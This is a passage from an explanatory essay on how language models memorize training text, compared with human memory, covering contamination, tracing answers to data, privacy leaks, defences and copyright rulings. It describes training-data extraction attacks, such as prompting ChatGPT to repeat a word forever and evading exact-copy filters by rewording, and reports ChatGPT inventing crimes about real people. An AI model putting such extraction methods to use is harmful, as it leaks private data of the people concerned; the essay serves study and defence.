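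He makes two arguments against attributing the advantage for recent facts to the model's architecture. The smallest Pythia model he tested lacked the advantage, although it encodes position the same way the larger ones do. And GPT-J's recall at first improved as he added filler before the question, whereas a built-in preference for recent text would have made it worse. He allows that the architecture may explain interference, since a mechanism that searches by similarity could easily confuse two facts about Paul.

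Later work has weakened his case. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of random nouns, which don't reflect how people tell stories. GPT-2 models that had to recall both the whole list and the last few items recalled the beginning and end best. A network that processed the list in both directions showed no advantage for the beginning, so that effect seems to depend partly on processing text in order. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows that the beginning and end of the input have the most influence on a transformer's output even before training.

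Janik also wanted to compare transformers with an equally capable model of a different design, but none existed at the time. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that Mamba, which is not a transformer, also recalls the beginning and end of its input better than the middle. It recalls recent text well because its architecture gives older input less and less weight.

Architecture and the demands of the task can therefore produce the position effects without human writing. They don't fully explain Janik's results, because influence before training isn't the same as accurate recall, and the smallest Pythia model still lacked the advantage for recent facts. His results on extra detail and spaced repetition are separate from the position effects. The spacing test is flawed, though, because putting a gap before the repeated list also moved the list closer to the question,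 so spacing may not have caused the improvement.

### The same problem, solved differently

Another explanation is that people and models face similar problems. John Anderson developed an approach called rational analysis, in which researchers ask what a good memory would do in a given environment before asking how it works. *Optimal forgetting* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2020) describes his argument that people forget information because they are less likely to need it as it gets older. An email, for instance, is more likely to matter within a day than after a month. Anderson and his colleagues found that the need for library books and for names in newspaper headlines declines over time in much the same way as human memory does.

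Nagy and colleagues add that a memory with limited room should keep the details that its general knowledge can't supply. They trained a network to compress chess positions. The network rebuilt positions from real games more accurately than shuffled ones, and training on more games widened the gap. The gap also widens in human players as they gain skill.

Rational analysis explains the effect of repetition on language models' memorization fairly well. A model has to predict a text each time it appears in the training data, so memorizing a text that appears hundreds of times improves the model's predictions more than memorizing one that appears once. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks. Transformers behaved as if they had memorized their training tasks when there were few of them, and as if they had learned a general rule when there were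 many. A theory based on rational analysis accounted for the switch.

Usefulness explains forgetting less well. A passage that a model saw early in training isn't less useful than one it saw later, but the model loses the earlier passage because later updates changed the weights. More generally, an explanation that applies to any well-adapted memory can't show that two memories have the same mechanism.

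### The risk of circular reasoning

The simulations by Spens and Burgess are the most detailed link between language models and human memory, but they are poor evidence that the two work alike. The 2026 version uses a language model to represent the neocortex, so the similarity is built in. Spens and Burgess say they "do not argue that modern LLMs mirror the brain". They also point out that the usual training method adjusts each connection using information from throughout the network, which real neurons probably can't do. The simulated hippocampus isn't independent of language models either, because it is a modern Hopfield network, which uses nearly the same equation as attention in language models.

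The match with human errors is real evidence, but it doesn't favor one mechanism over another. Nagy and colleagues used different networks, with no artificial hippocampus, and also produced false memories for words and distortions of drawings caused by their labels. Any system that compresses what it stores and fills the gaps from experience would probably make such errors.

Tests on people would be more informative. For example, Spens and Burgess predict that healthy people will remember an object seen from an odd angle as if they had seen it from a more usual one, and that patients with hippocampal damage will do so less. That result would support their theory of the brain, but it would provide no evidence about how Llama 3.1 70B recites *Harry Potter*.

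## Does exact recall count against understanding?

A model's ability to recite *Harry Potter* might suggest that everything else it writes is also rearranged stored text. Two well-known criticisms of language models come close to this argument, though neither relies mainly on recitation as evidence.

### Parrots and blurry pictures

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model trained on text receives only the forms of a language, such as written words, without the meanings paired with them. It adds that people in conversation intend to communicate something and keep in mind what the listener knows, while a model does neither. On this view, readers supply whatever meaning they find in its output. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, and calls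 it a "stochastic parrot".

The paper treats the extraction of training data as a privacy risk, whether or not the output seems coherent. A model that never repeated a sentence from its training data would still be a parrot in the paper's sense, because that data contains only linguistic forms.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compares ChatGPT to a photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company noticed that its copy of a floor plan labeled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square meters each. The copier had saved space by storing labels that looked alike only once. The copy was readable but wrong. Chiang thinks ChatGPT's false statements arise in a similar way, because a program that keeps only a compressed version of the web has to fill in what it threw away.

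Chiang argues that ChatGPT seems to understand because it rephrases web pages instead of quoting them. Teachers take it as a good sign when a student explains something in her own words, so people give ChatGPT the same credit. If it always quoted the pages exactly, they would think of it as a slightly better search engine.

Chiang also says that a user looking for an exact quotation will never find one. The extraction studies have found exact quotations from some books, but he is about right for most training text, because a model's weights can hold so little of it.

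Compressing a text doesn't rule out understanding it. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who offers a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, believes that the best compression requires understanding. Chiang explains why with the example of a file containing a million arithmetic problems. The most compact way to store it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and keep a calculator program, which could also solve problems that aren't in the file. He objects that GPT-3 hadn't worked out the rules. It could add and subtract two-digit numbers but was right only 10% of the time with five-digit numbers, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. That was fair evidence about GPT-3, but it is weak evidence about models that now help to prove theorems.

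The answer depends largely on what counts as understanding. Bender and colleagues require communicative intent and a link to meaning, which a test score could hardly demonstrate. Most experiments address the narrower question of whether a model can apply what it has learned to cases whose answers it hasn't stored.

### Can exact recall and understanding go together?

John Basinger recited *Paradise Lost* almost word for word, and he had learned it partly by studying its meaning. So in people, at least, exact recall doesn't count against understanding. But recall alone isn't enough to show understanding, since someone can also memorize a prayer in a language they don't speak.

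Recall and reasoning also seem partly separable inside models. When Merullo and colleagues removed the components that a model relied on for recitation, the model could still reason logically. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts earlier evidence that a single pattern of internal activity can distinguish inputs that require reasoning from those that require recalling facts.

Memorization can even help a model with new cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers programs that learn to label examples, such as photos of plants. Feldman counts an example's label as memorized if the program gives the right label after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it. Many real datasets have a "long tail" of rare kinds of examples, and the program may see only one example of a given kind. Memorizing that example's label can help it label new examples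 of the same kind.

Suppose 5,000 rare species each account for 1 in 100,000 plant photos, so that together they make up 5%. In a random training set of 100,000 photos, about 37% of these species will appear exactly once. Those species will account for about 1.8% of new photos, and a program that learns nothing from single examples will have to guess the species in each one. A program that does learn from single examples can't memorize only the useful ones because, as the review *SoK* (2023) explains, a mislabeled photo and the only photo of a rare species are statistically indistinguishable during training.

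Experiments with images support Feldman's theory, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorized rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them. But according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

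The theory doesn't explain why a model recites novels. It is about memorizing labels, and a program can learn that a photo shows a rare orchid without being able to reproduce the photo. It is also about rare examples, whereas models mostly recite texts that appear many times. By Feldman's definition, a model hardly memorizes any single copy of *Harry Potter*, because removing one copy among hundreds would change very little.

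### Does paraphrase show understanding?

The opposite argument is that a model must understand a story if it can retell it in different words and makes the kinds of mistakes a person would. This reasoning works fairly well for people. Bartlett's readers had seen only one version of "The War of the Ghosts", so any new wording had to be their own, and changing seal hunting to fishing required some grasp of what the men were doing.

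A model may have seen hundreds of summaries of a popular novel, so its own summary could draw heavily on them. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could generally answer questions about a person only after training on several versions of that person's biography.

Output that is worded differently from the training data can still be memorized. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* gives examples of model-written programs that reproduce the logic of a function in the training data but share little of its text. A test for verbatim copying would not detect this memorization.

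Human-like errors are no better as evidence of understanding. The search program that accepted the lure "sleep" in Barman and colleagues' test only compared lists of numbers, and few people would say it understood sleep.

Paraphrase is better evidence of understanding when the text is new. If someone pastes in a letter they wrote this morning, the model can't have seen anyone else's summary of it. A good summary shows that the model can apply general skills to new material, though not how it does so.

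### Contaminated tests

Researchers face the same difficulty with any test of reasoning, because a model may already have seen the questions, a problem called contamination. The usual safeguard is to keep test questions out of the training data, but Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that developers can't reasonably do this with trillions of tokens. Filters that look for matching words miss reworded questions, which can also raise scores.

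A model can answer some test questions by remembering a definition, even if the test never leaked into its training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has read a list of fallacies doesn't have to reason to answer it.

Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, measured how much familiar material can raise scores on tests of story understanding. In one of their six tasks, models read dialogue from TV shows without the speakers' names and had to identify who was speaking. When the researchers replaced the characters' names with names from another culture (Sheldon became Jie Zhang, for example), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 30 points. On the other five tasks,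 the drops ranged from 2.8 to 17.2 points. Three graduate students answered questions with and without the changes, and their accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points.

The models clearly depended on remembering the shows. Jiang and Ferraro go further and attribute the drop to the loss of verbatim memory, but changing the names also makes it harder to use general knowledge of a character's personality. A human fan of the show might lose that advantage too. Two of the three students had never seen the series, so they had little of this knowledge to lose.

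The researchers also conclude that prompts can steer models toward reasoning. In the tests with changed names, they tried telling models to work from relationships, events and personality traits instead of recalling the script. That instruction lowered the score in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task and raised it in two. The prompt may have discouraged recall, but there is little sign that better reasoning replaced it.

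Newer models also benefit from recognizing a test. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), models tried to find the best value of a mathematical function by proposing inputs and seeing the results. Some were functions that researchers often use for testing. The models' written reasoning showed when they recognized a function, and around that point their remaining error tended to shrink by several orders of magnitude. Recognition helped less when the researchers disguised the functions by transforming their inputs and outputs.

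### Changing the problem

One way to separate recall from reasoning is to alter a familiar problem. Early results looked bad for language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for instance, changed the names and numbers in arithmetic word problems, which would hardly affect a student who understood the method, and reported that the models' scores fell.

By 2026 the best models handled such changes much better. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested this with logic puzzles such as Muddy Children. In a simple version, two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks each whether she knows if she is muddy. At first neither does. When he asks again, each can reason that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have known at once, so she must be muddy.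 In general, if *k* children are muddy and the father says at least *q* are, the muddy ones know in round *k* − *q* + 1.

The researchers kept the logic and invented new stories, such as gymnasts working out whether they had reached an Olympic final. They also made versions with altered logic, in which each character could see only a random selection of the others. The formula no longer works for these, so a solver has to list the possible arrangements and rule them out round by round. With ten children, at least eight of them muddy, there are 56 arrangements at the start.

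The table shows the scores of the four models that could reliably solve the standard puzzle. A perfect score is 1, and guessing between yes and no would give about 0.5. Models could also answer "I don't know", which was always wrong in these tests, so scores could fall well below 0.5.

| Model | Classic story, standard logic | New story, standard logic | Classic story, altered logic | New story, altered logic |
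|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Changing a puzzle's story made almost no difference when its standard logic stayed the same, so these models weren't simply reciting answers to famous puzzles. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the models match a problem to a familiar template and apply its solution. On this account, memorization is the extreme case, in which the same problem was already in the model's training data.

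The low scores with altered logic are harder to interpret because the altered puzzles are both less familiar and much more difficult, and the researchers didn't test people on them. The prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, which disadvantages a model that doesn't reason before answering. Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did little better than chance even on the standard Muddy Children puzzle.

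Comparing the last two columns gives better evidence for templates. GPT-5 did worse with the classic stories than with the new ones, although the logic was identical. The familiar story probably led GPT-5 to a familiar solution that no longer worked.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes a similar mistake. Nine models answered questions that were worded like riddles but had no trick. For example, a real riddle might ask what has hands but can't clap (a clock), while a question without a trick might ask what has hands and can clap. The models looked for a clever interpretation of the questions without a trick 49.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for real riddles.

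These errors resemble the effects of schemas in people. Bartlett's readers also let a familiar pattern override the text, and nobody concludes that they couldn't understand stories. A model that fails on an altered problem may have relied on the wrong pattern in that case. To show that it can only rely on familiar patterns, researchers would need to find that it keeps failing on new problems no harder than the ones it can solve.

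### Tracing answers to training data

Another approach is to look for the documents that an answer came from. The ideal test would be to remove one document from the training data, train the model again from the beginning and see whether its answer changes. That is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with a method called influence functions. In simplified form,

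influence = **a** · **H**⁻¹**d**

Here **d** lists how training on the document would push each model weight, and **a** lists how much a change in each weight would raise the log-probability of the answer. **H**⁻¹ corrects for how much each change would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. A document scores high if training on it pushes the weights in directions that make the answer more probable.

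Researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%.

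The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often explained a method rather than giving the answer. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and weren't retrieving answers.

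This is good evidence for simple arithmetic but weaker for the other tasks. An answer can't be influential if it isn't in the documents. When the researchers searched part of their sample, they found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer to only one. For slopes and equations, they found just three steps. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the training data, so more influential ones could be missing. Ruis and colleagues do expect models to retrieve answers when contaminated data appears often enough.

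*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives some experimental evidence that procedures matter. Models that first trained on abstract procedural data, which a few lines of code can generate, later learned faster and did better at language, code and informal mathematics. These gains can't have come from answers in the abstract data, because it contained none.

Simpler tracing tools look for exact matches. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes one that compares a model's response word for word with its entire training data in about 4.5 seconds. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it on a model's answers to moral questions and found little copying. Of the words that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in its final decision. However, a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so there is less room for copying.

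A lack of exact matches doesn't show that an answer is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming a program's variables made OLMoTrace much worse than a rival method at finding the source of longer snippets. Finding where in its training data a model learned even a plain fact is an open research question, according to *NanoKnow* (2026).

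### Problems with no stored answer

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by writing a test after a model's training ends. The new questions can still resemble old ones, though, and may end up in the next model's training data. An unsolved problem is a stricter test, because nobody has written down the answer.

AI has helped solve several famous mathematical problems. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three results from November. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time without any outside force. Together with Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture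 about the distribution of prime numbers. That proof is an enormous file written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, because they didn't exist when it was trained. That is enough to reject the claim that models can only retrieve stored answers. The weaker claim, that they recombine stored material, is harder to test. Tao notes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes mathematicians expected to work, and that the Riemann proof appears to draw on modern developments in two established fields. In September, Tao (2026) described an earlier result by Alpöge and Buckmaster as an extension of an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. But human mathematicians also build on existing methods, so if this counts as mere recombination, much of their work does too. The results also don't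 show what a model could do alone, because mathematicians worked on the proofs.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish between a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians see why a theorem is true. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the main ideas, but with AI a proof can be logical without being intelligible. They are concerned with what human readers learn from a proof, but their point also applies to the models. A long, correct proof is strong evidence that a human author understood the subject, but we may not be able to infer the same about a machine.

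Mathematics is also an unusually favorable subject for a system that has only forms. Lean checks a proof by applying formal rules to symbols, so it can check a proof about fluids without any information about physical fluids. A machine-checked proof therefore can't settle whether a model understands what words such as "river" refer to, which is closer to what Bender and colleagues had in mind.

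## What does memorization mean for private and copyrighted text?

If a model can reproduce someone's phone number or a novelist's book, the person affected cares about what the model outputs and whether its developer can prevent it, not whether the model understands the text. Courts have also had to consider whether the model's weights are themselves a copy, even if nobody ever extracts the text.

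### True details and false ones

A model may repeat true personal details exactly. In a 2021 study, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to print one person's full name and correct postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

A model may also give true details in its own words. In 2022 Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, asked GPT-3 about her editor, Mat Honan. It correctly replied that he lived in San Francisco with a wife and two young daughters, but it got the daughters' names wrong and gave a wrong phone number and credit card number. Some of the correct details could have been lucky guesses, since many technology journalists live in San Francisco.

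A model may also generate false claims about a real person. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

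We would expect false details like these from research on human memory, because people also fill gaps with plausible material. An Australian case from 2023 looks even more like a human error. ChatGPT told users that Brian Hood, a mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported it. One of Bartlett's readers mixed up two characters in much the same way. Holmen's case resembles human error less closely, because he had no connection to any such crime that ChatGPT could have distorted.

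Human memory is a poor guide to how language models repeat text word for word, though. Few people who glance at a stranger's email signature could recite the phone number a year later. Someone who thinks of a language model as a well-read acquaintance will therefore worry about gossip and mistakes, and underestimate the risk that it will reproduce the number exactly.

### How much personal data leaks?

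Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 GPT-2 outputs they had selected as likely to be memorized. They confirmed 604 as copies of training text, and 32 of those contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Because they had searched for memorized text, these figures don't measure how often GPT-2 would print someone's details in ordinary use.

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had extracted training text from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to print other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal information, including the email signature of a company's founder. This was also a deliberate attack, and Lemley and Cooper write in *Probabilistic "Copies"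 in Generative AI Models* (2026) that it is poorly understood how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to make them.

For *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) made up 100 customer records, each with a name, email address, phone number and account ID. They mixed the records into 1,000 arithmetic problems and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture for six passes. The model reproduced no records in full when each appeared once in the mixture, 77% when each appeared three times, and all of them when each appeared eight times. In the three-copy version, rewording the request made almost no difference. That is a privacy concern because an attacker wouldn't need to know how the original document began.

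The setting exaggerates the risk because, as in Orhan's experiments, the dataset was small and the test came straight after training.

But later training can also make personal data retrievable again. In 2023 researchers at Indiana University fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a short list of names and email addresses of *New York Times* employees, then asked it for the addresses of others. The *Times* reported that 80% of the work addresses the model returned were correct, while many of the personal ones were wrong. The result for work addresses may overstate memorization, because these addresses usually follow a pattern. A model that had learned the pattern from the short list could work out a colleague's address from the name alone, without having memorized it. That would still leak the address in a sense, but a person could infer it the same way.

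Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*. They tested models repeatedly during training. Some personal details that they couldn't extract just after the model had seen them became extractable after it trained on similar-looking details of other people. In some settings, up to a third of the memorized details followed this pattern. Similar material helped recall here, although it often interferes with recall in both people and models. They also found that removing some people's details and retraining could make other people's previously safe details extractable.

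So a developer who tests a model once and finds no leaks can't assume that it won't leak later, especially if customers can fine-tune it. The experiments with plot summaries showed the same for books.

### Preventing memorization during training

Removing duplicates from the training data is the simplest defence, since repetition is the main reason models memorize exact wording. In 2022, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on data without duplicates produced memorized text about ten times less often.

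However, software that removes duplicates looks for matching documents or long matching passages. It would keep all three copies of a person's phone number that appears on a company website, in a conference program and in a leaked spreadsheet, with different text around it each time.

Differential privacy is different because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Imagine training a model twice, once with a certain record in the data and once without it. For any output or set of outputs, the guarantee says that

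P(with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(without the record) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The smaller ε is, the less difference the record can make, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To achieve this, the training program limits how far any single example can push the weights, then adds random noise to every update.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way from the beginning. Its ε was 2, which means that, ignoring δ, including a record could multiply the chance of any given output by at most about 7.4. If a model trained without someone's record had a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing their phone number, a model trained with it would have at most about a 7-in-a-billion chance. Google's tests found no detectable memorization.

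VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it weakens quickly when information repeats across sequences. If the phone number appears in ten sequences, the factor becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the upper limit on the chance rises to nearly one in two. The true chance may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer ensures it. The noise also makes the model worse. Google compared its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

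Another method, which needs less computation, is to leave gaps in what the model learns. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed skipping some tokens when calculating how to adjust the weights. The model still reads those tokens, but training never teaches it to produce them. Whether a token is skipped depends on the words just before it, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. When the model later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess tends to make the text that follows differ from the original.

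Apertus, a family of open models that Swiss universities released in 2025, uses this method and skips about 2% of tokens. Its developers inserted book excerpts into the training data up to 128 times. When the models continued these excerpts, their output overlapped with the original text hardly more than it did for unfamiliar text.

This method works better for books than for personal details. A 500-token page has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of containing no gap (0.98 multiplied by itself 500 times), while a six-token phone number has an 89% chance. Developers who want to protect phone numbers have to remove them from the data instead, and the Apertus team deleted some kinds of personal information, such as email addresses. The method can also fail if two editions of a novel differ slightly before a given word, because the program may skip that word in one edition and train the model on it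 in the other.

Skipping tokens has no obvious counterpart in human learning, but its effect is a little like that of poor rehearsal. An actor who always mumbles the same word in a speech will not remember it on stage. The actor can often work out the missing word and carry on, and a model may get past some of its gaps in the same way.

### Blocking and removing what a model has memorized

Companies can also leave the model unchanged and use a filter that compares each reply with the training data and blocks long exact copies. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) argue that this gives a "false sense of privacy". They built a filter that blocked every exact copy and still found it easy to extract memorized text, sometimes just by asking for it in a slightly different style.

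Filters are even less precise when the problem is a false statement. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's. This keeps it from repeating the false story about bribery, but also from telling the true one or naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

Unlearning is meant to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a text. How well it works depends greatly on the data. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods at settings that kept at least 90% of a model's usefulness. On a Llama model, one leading method cut the reproduction of memorized chat conversations by 88.8% but of memorized arithmetic problems by only 2.2%.

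Text that a model seems to have forgotten may also return. A 2024 study found that models that still worked well after unlearning had kept about 21% of what they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. Lemley and Cooper say it may be impossible to remove information from a model entirely.

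Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. A small program detects activity associated with memorized text and intervenes only when that activity is strong enough. The table shows the results for the invented customer records.

| Copies of each record | Records extracted, no correction | Moderate correction | Strong correction | Arithmetic score, no correction | Arithmetic score, strong correction |
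|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59.7% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 77% | 59% | 1% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 60.0% | 47.3% |

With three copies, strong correction nearly eliminated extraction but ruined the model's arithmetic. With eight copies, most of the records were still extracted. Zhang and colleagues write that these results "do not constitute a privacy guarantee".

They also tested whether suppressing the exact wording of ordinary training text suppresses its meaning. On a Pythia model, weak correction reduced the share of passages reproduced exactly from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Stronger corrections lowered both figures.

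The measure is too crude to show that the model loses the wording of a text before its meaning, as people do. It counts any inexact output whose embedding is close enough to the original's, so a passage with one altered comma would qualify, and so might a passage that is similar only because the prompt set the topic. Zhang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it can't separate leaked information from legitimate similarity. The total of exact and inexact matches also fell, from about 84% to 60%. Weak correction most likely turned some exact copies into near-copies and stopped others altogether. A company that reported only the drop in exact copies would still overstate how much text it had protected.

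Keeping personal details out of the training data is still the best way to protect them. Every later safeguard either makes the model somewhat less capable or can fail when someone rewords the request.

### Do the weights contain the text?

AI companies have often said that their models don't store copies of their training data. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. In court, companies say that models retain statistical patterns or correlations.

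This description is accurate but incomplete. Nobody can point to the part of Llama 3.1 70B that holds the first page of *Harry Potter*, but Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the format in which a model stores text doesn't matter. A music file also needs a program to turn it into a song. If a model can produce a long passage that it could not plausibly have produced by chance, the passage must be encoded in its weights.

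Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) object in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* with a comparison to brain scans. Researchers can record the brain activity of someone looking at a picture and use a program to reconstruct a rough version of the picture. Nobody would call the scan a copy of the picture, since the program supplies so much of the result. They argue that a prompt plays a similar role in extraction, so copyright law should focus on what a model outputs rather than what it has memorized.

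Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction needs no separate program to supply the missing parts, because the model that holds the information also writes it out. Their reply is more convincing than the objection when a model continues from a few opening words, because those words can't contain the rest of the novel and the same model assigns an extremely low probability to books it wasn't trained on. The objection is stronger when the prompt is a detailed plot summary, which supplies many of the names and events.

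The dispute is also partly about words, because copyright law has its own definition of a copy.

### When is a model a copy?

Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. Lemley and Cooper point out that the definition contradicts itself. Under a literal reading, a work is fixed only if the author authorized the fixation, so nobody could make an infringing copy. Courts have ignored this contradiction, but it means the wording alone won't settle a new case.

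They expect courts to ask how easily the text can be extracted from the model. Llama 3.1 70B produces all of *Harry Potter* from a short opening every time, so a court would probably find a copy in the model. They don't expect a court to find a copy of *Sandman Slim*. Given the first few sentences, the model wrote its own hard-boiled monologue. It did name the hero, James Stark, who wasn't in the prompt, so it had evidently retained something about the novel, perhaps about as much as a person who had read it once.

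The hard cases lie in between, such as a passage that comes out once in a thousand attempts. The model can also produce the other 999 outputs, and few people would say that it contains copies of all of them. Microsoft Word can produce any novel too, but only if somebody types it. Lemley and Cooper therefore suggest that the model holds ingredients rather than a copy. They also give the counterargument that the memorized passage might have a probability of one in a thousand, while each of the others has a probability of one in a hundred million, and that this difference exists only because the model trained on the book.

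Under Lemley and Cooper's test, a model could become an infringing copy without any change to its weights if someone invents a better extraction method. They accept that whether a model counts as a copy may change with the evidence, and they call the likely state of the law unsatisfying as policy. Lemley previously represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

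If a court found that a model contains a copy of a book, that would matter even if no user ever saw the text. Each new copy of the model's weights would also copy the book, which is a particular problem for companies that let anyone download their models. Authors could ask a court to order the model's destruction. The company could still argue that the copying is too trivial to count because users can't reach the text, or that it is fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission.

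### The model as a reader

Companies and some judges compare training with reading. A person may read many novels, absorb their style and write a new one without paying again. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup wrote that it would be unthinkable to charge people for a book "each time they recall it from memory". He found that training Anthropic's models was fair use.

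Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected part of the comparison. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

His objection was about the market, but memory research suggests another. Comparing the model to a reader is reasonable for most books, since both keep little of the wording, but the comparison fails for a heavily memorized book. A typical reader of *1984* remembers Winston Smith and perhaps the first line. Only someone like John Basinger, who learned *Paradise Lost* by heart, retains close to as much of a book's wording as Llama 3.1 70B retains of *1984*.

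Even Basinger's example helps the companies less than it might seem. The law doesn't treat a singer's memory of a song as a copy, although she may infringe copyright if she records it. But nobody can duplicate her memory and hand it out, whereas anyone can download Llama's weights. Comparing a model to a reader explains why learning from books might be lawful, but it is of little use in judging a file that contains some of them.

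### What the courts have decided

When Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, more than a hundred AI copyright suits were pending, but no US court had ruled on whether a model's weights are a copy of the text it memorized.

In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed, without deciding, that the models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books. He still found the training lawful, partly because the authors didn't claim that any infringing text had reached users. But he ruled against Anthropic for building a library of pirated books. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company later settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement therefore concerned how Anthropic obtained the books, not what Claude memorized.

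Chhabria had dismissed an early claim that Llama was itself an adaptation of the authors' books. *The rare bug is an existential threat* recounts the hearing, where he said the claim would mean putting Llama next to Sarah Silverman's book and finding them similar, which "makes my head explode". In 2025 he ruled for Meta on fair use, mainly because the authors offered too little evidence of market harm. He also noted that even prompts designed to extract training text produced no more than 50 words from any of their books. Later tests of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, for whom the case is named, are consistent with that finding. The evidence for a claim by the publisher of *Harry Potter* would be very different.

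In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court went further in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, holding that memorizing song lyrics in a model's weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that its models reflect what they learned from the data as a whole and store no particular text. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

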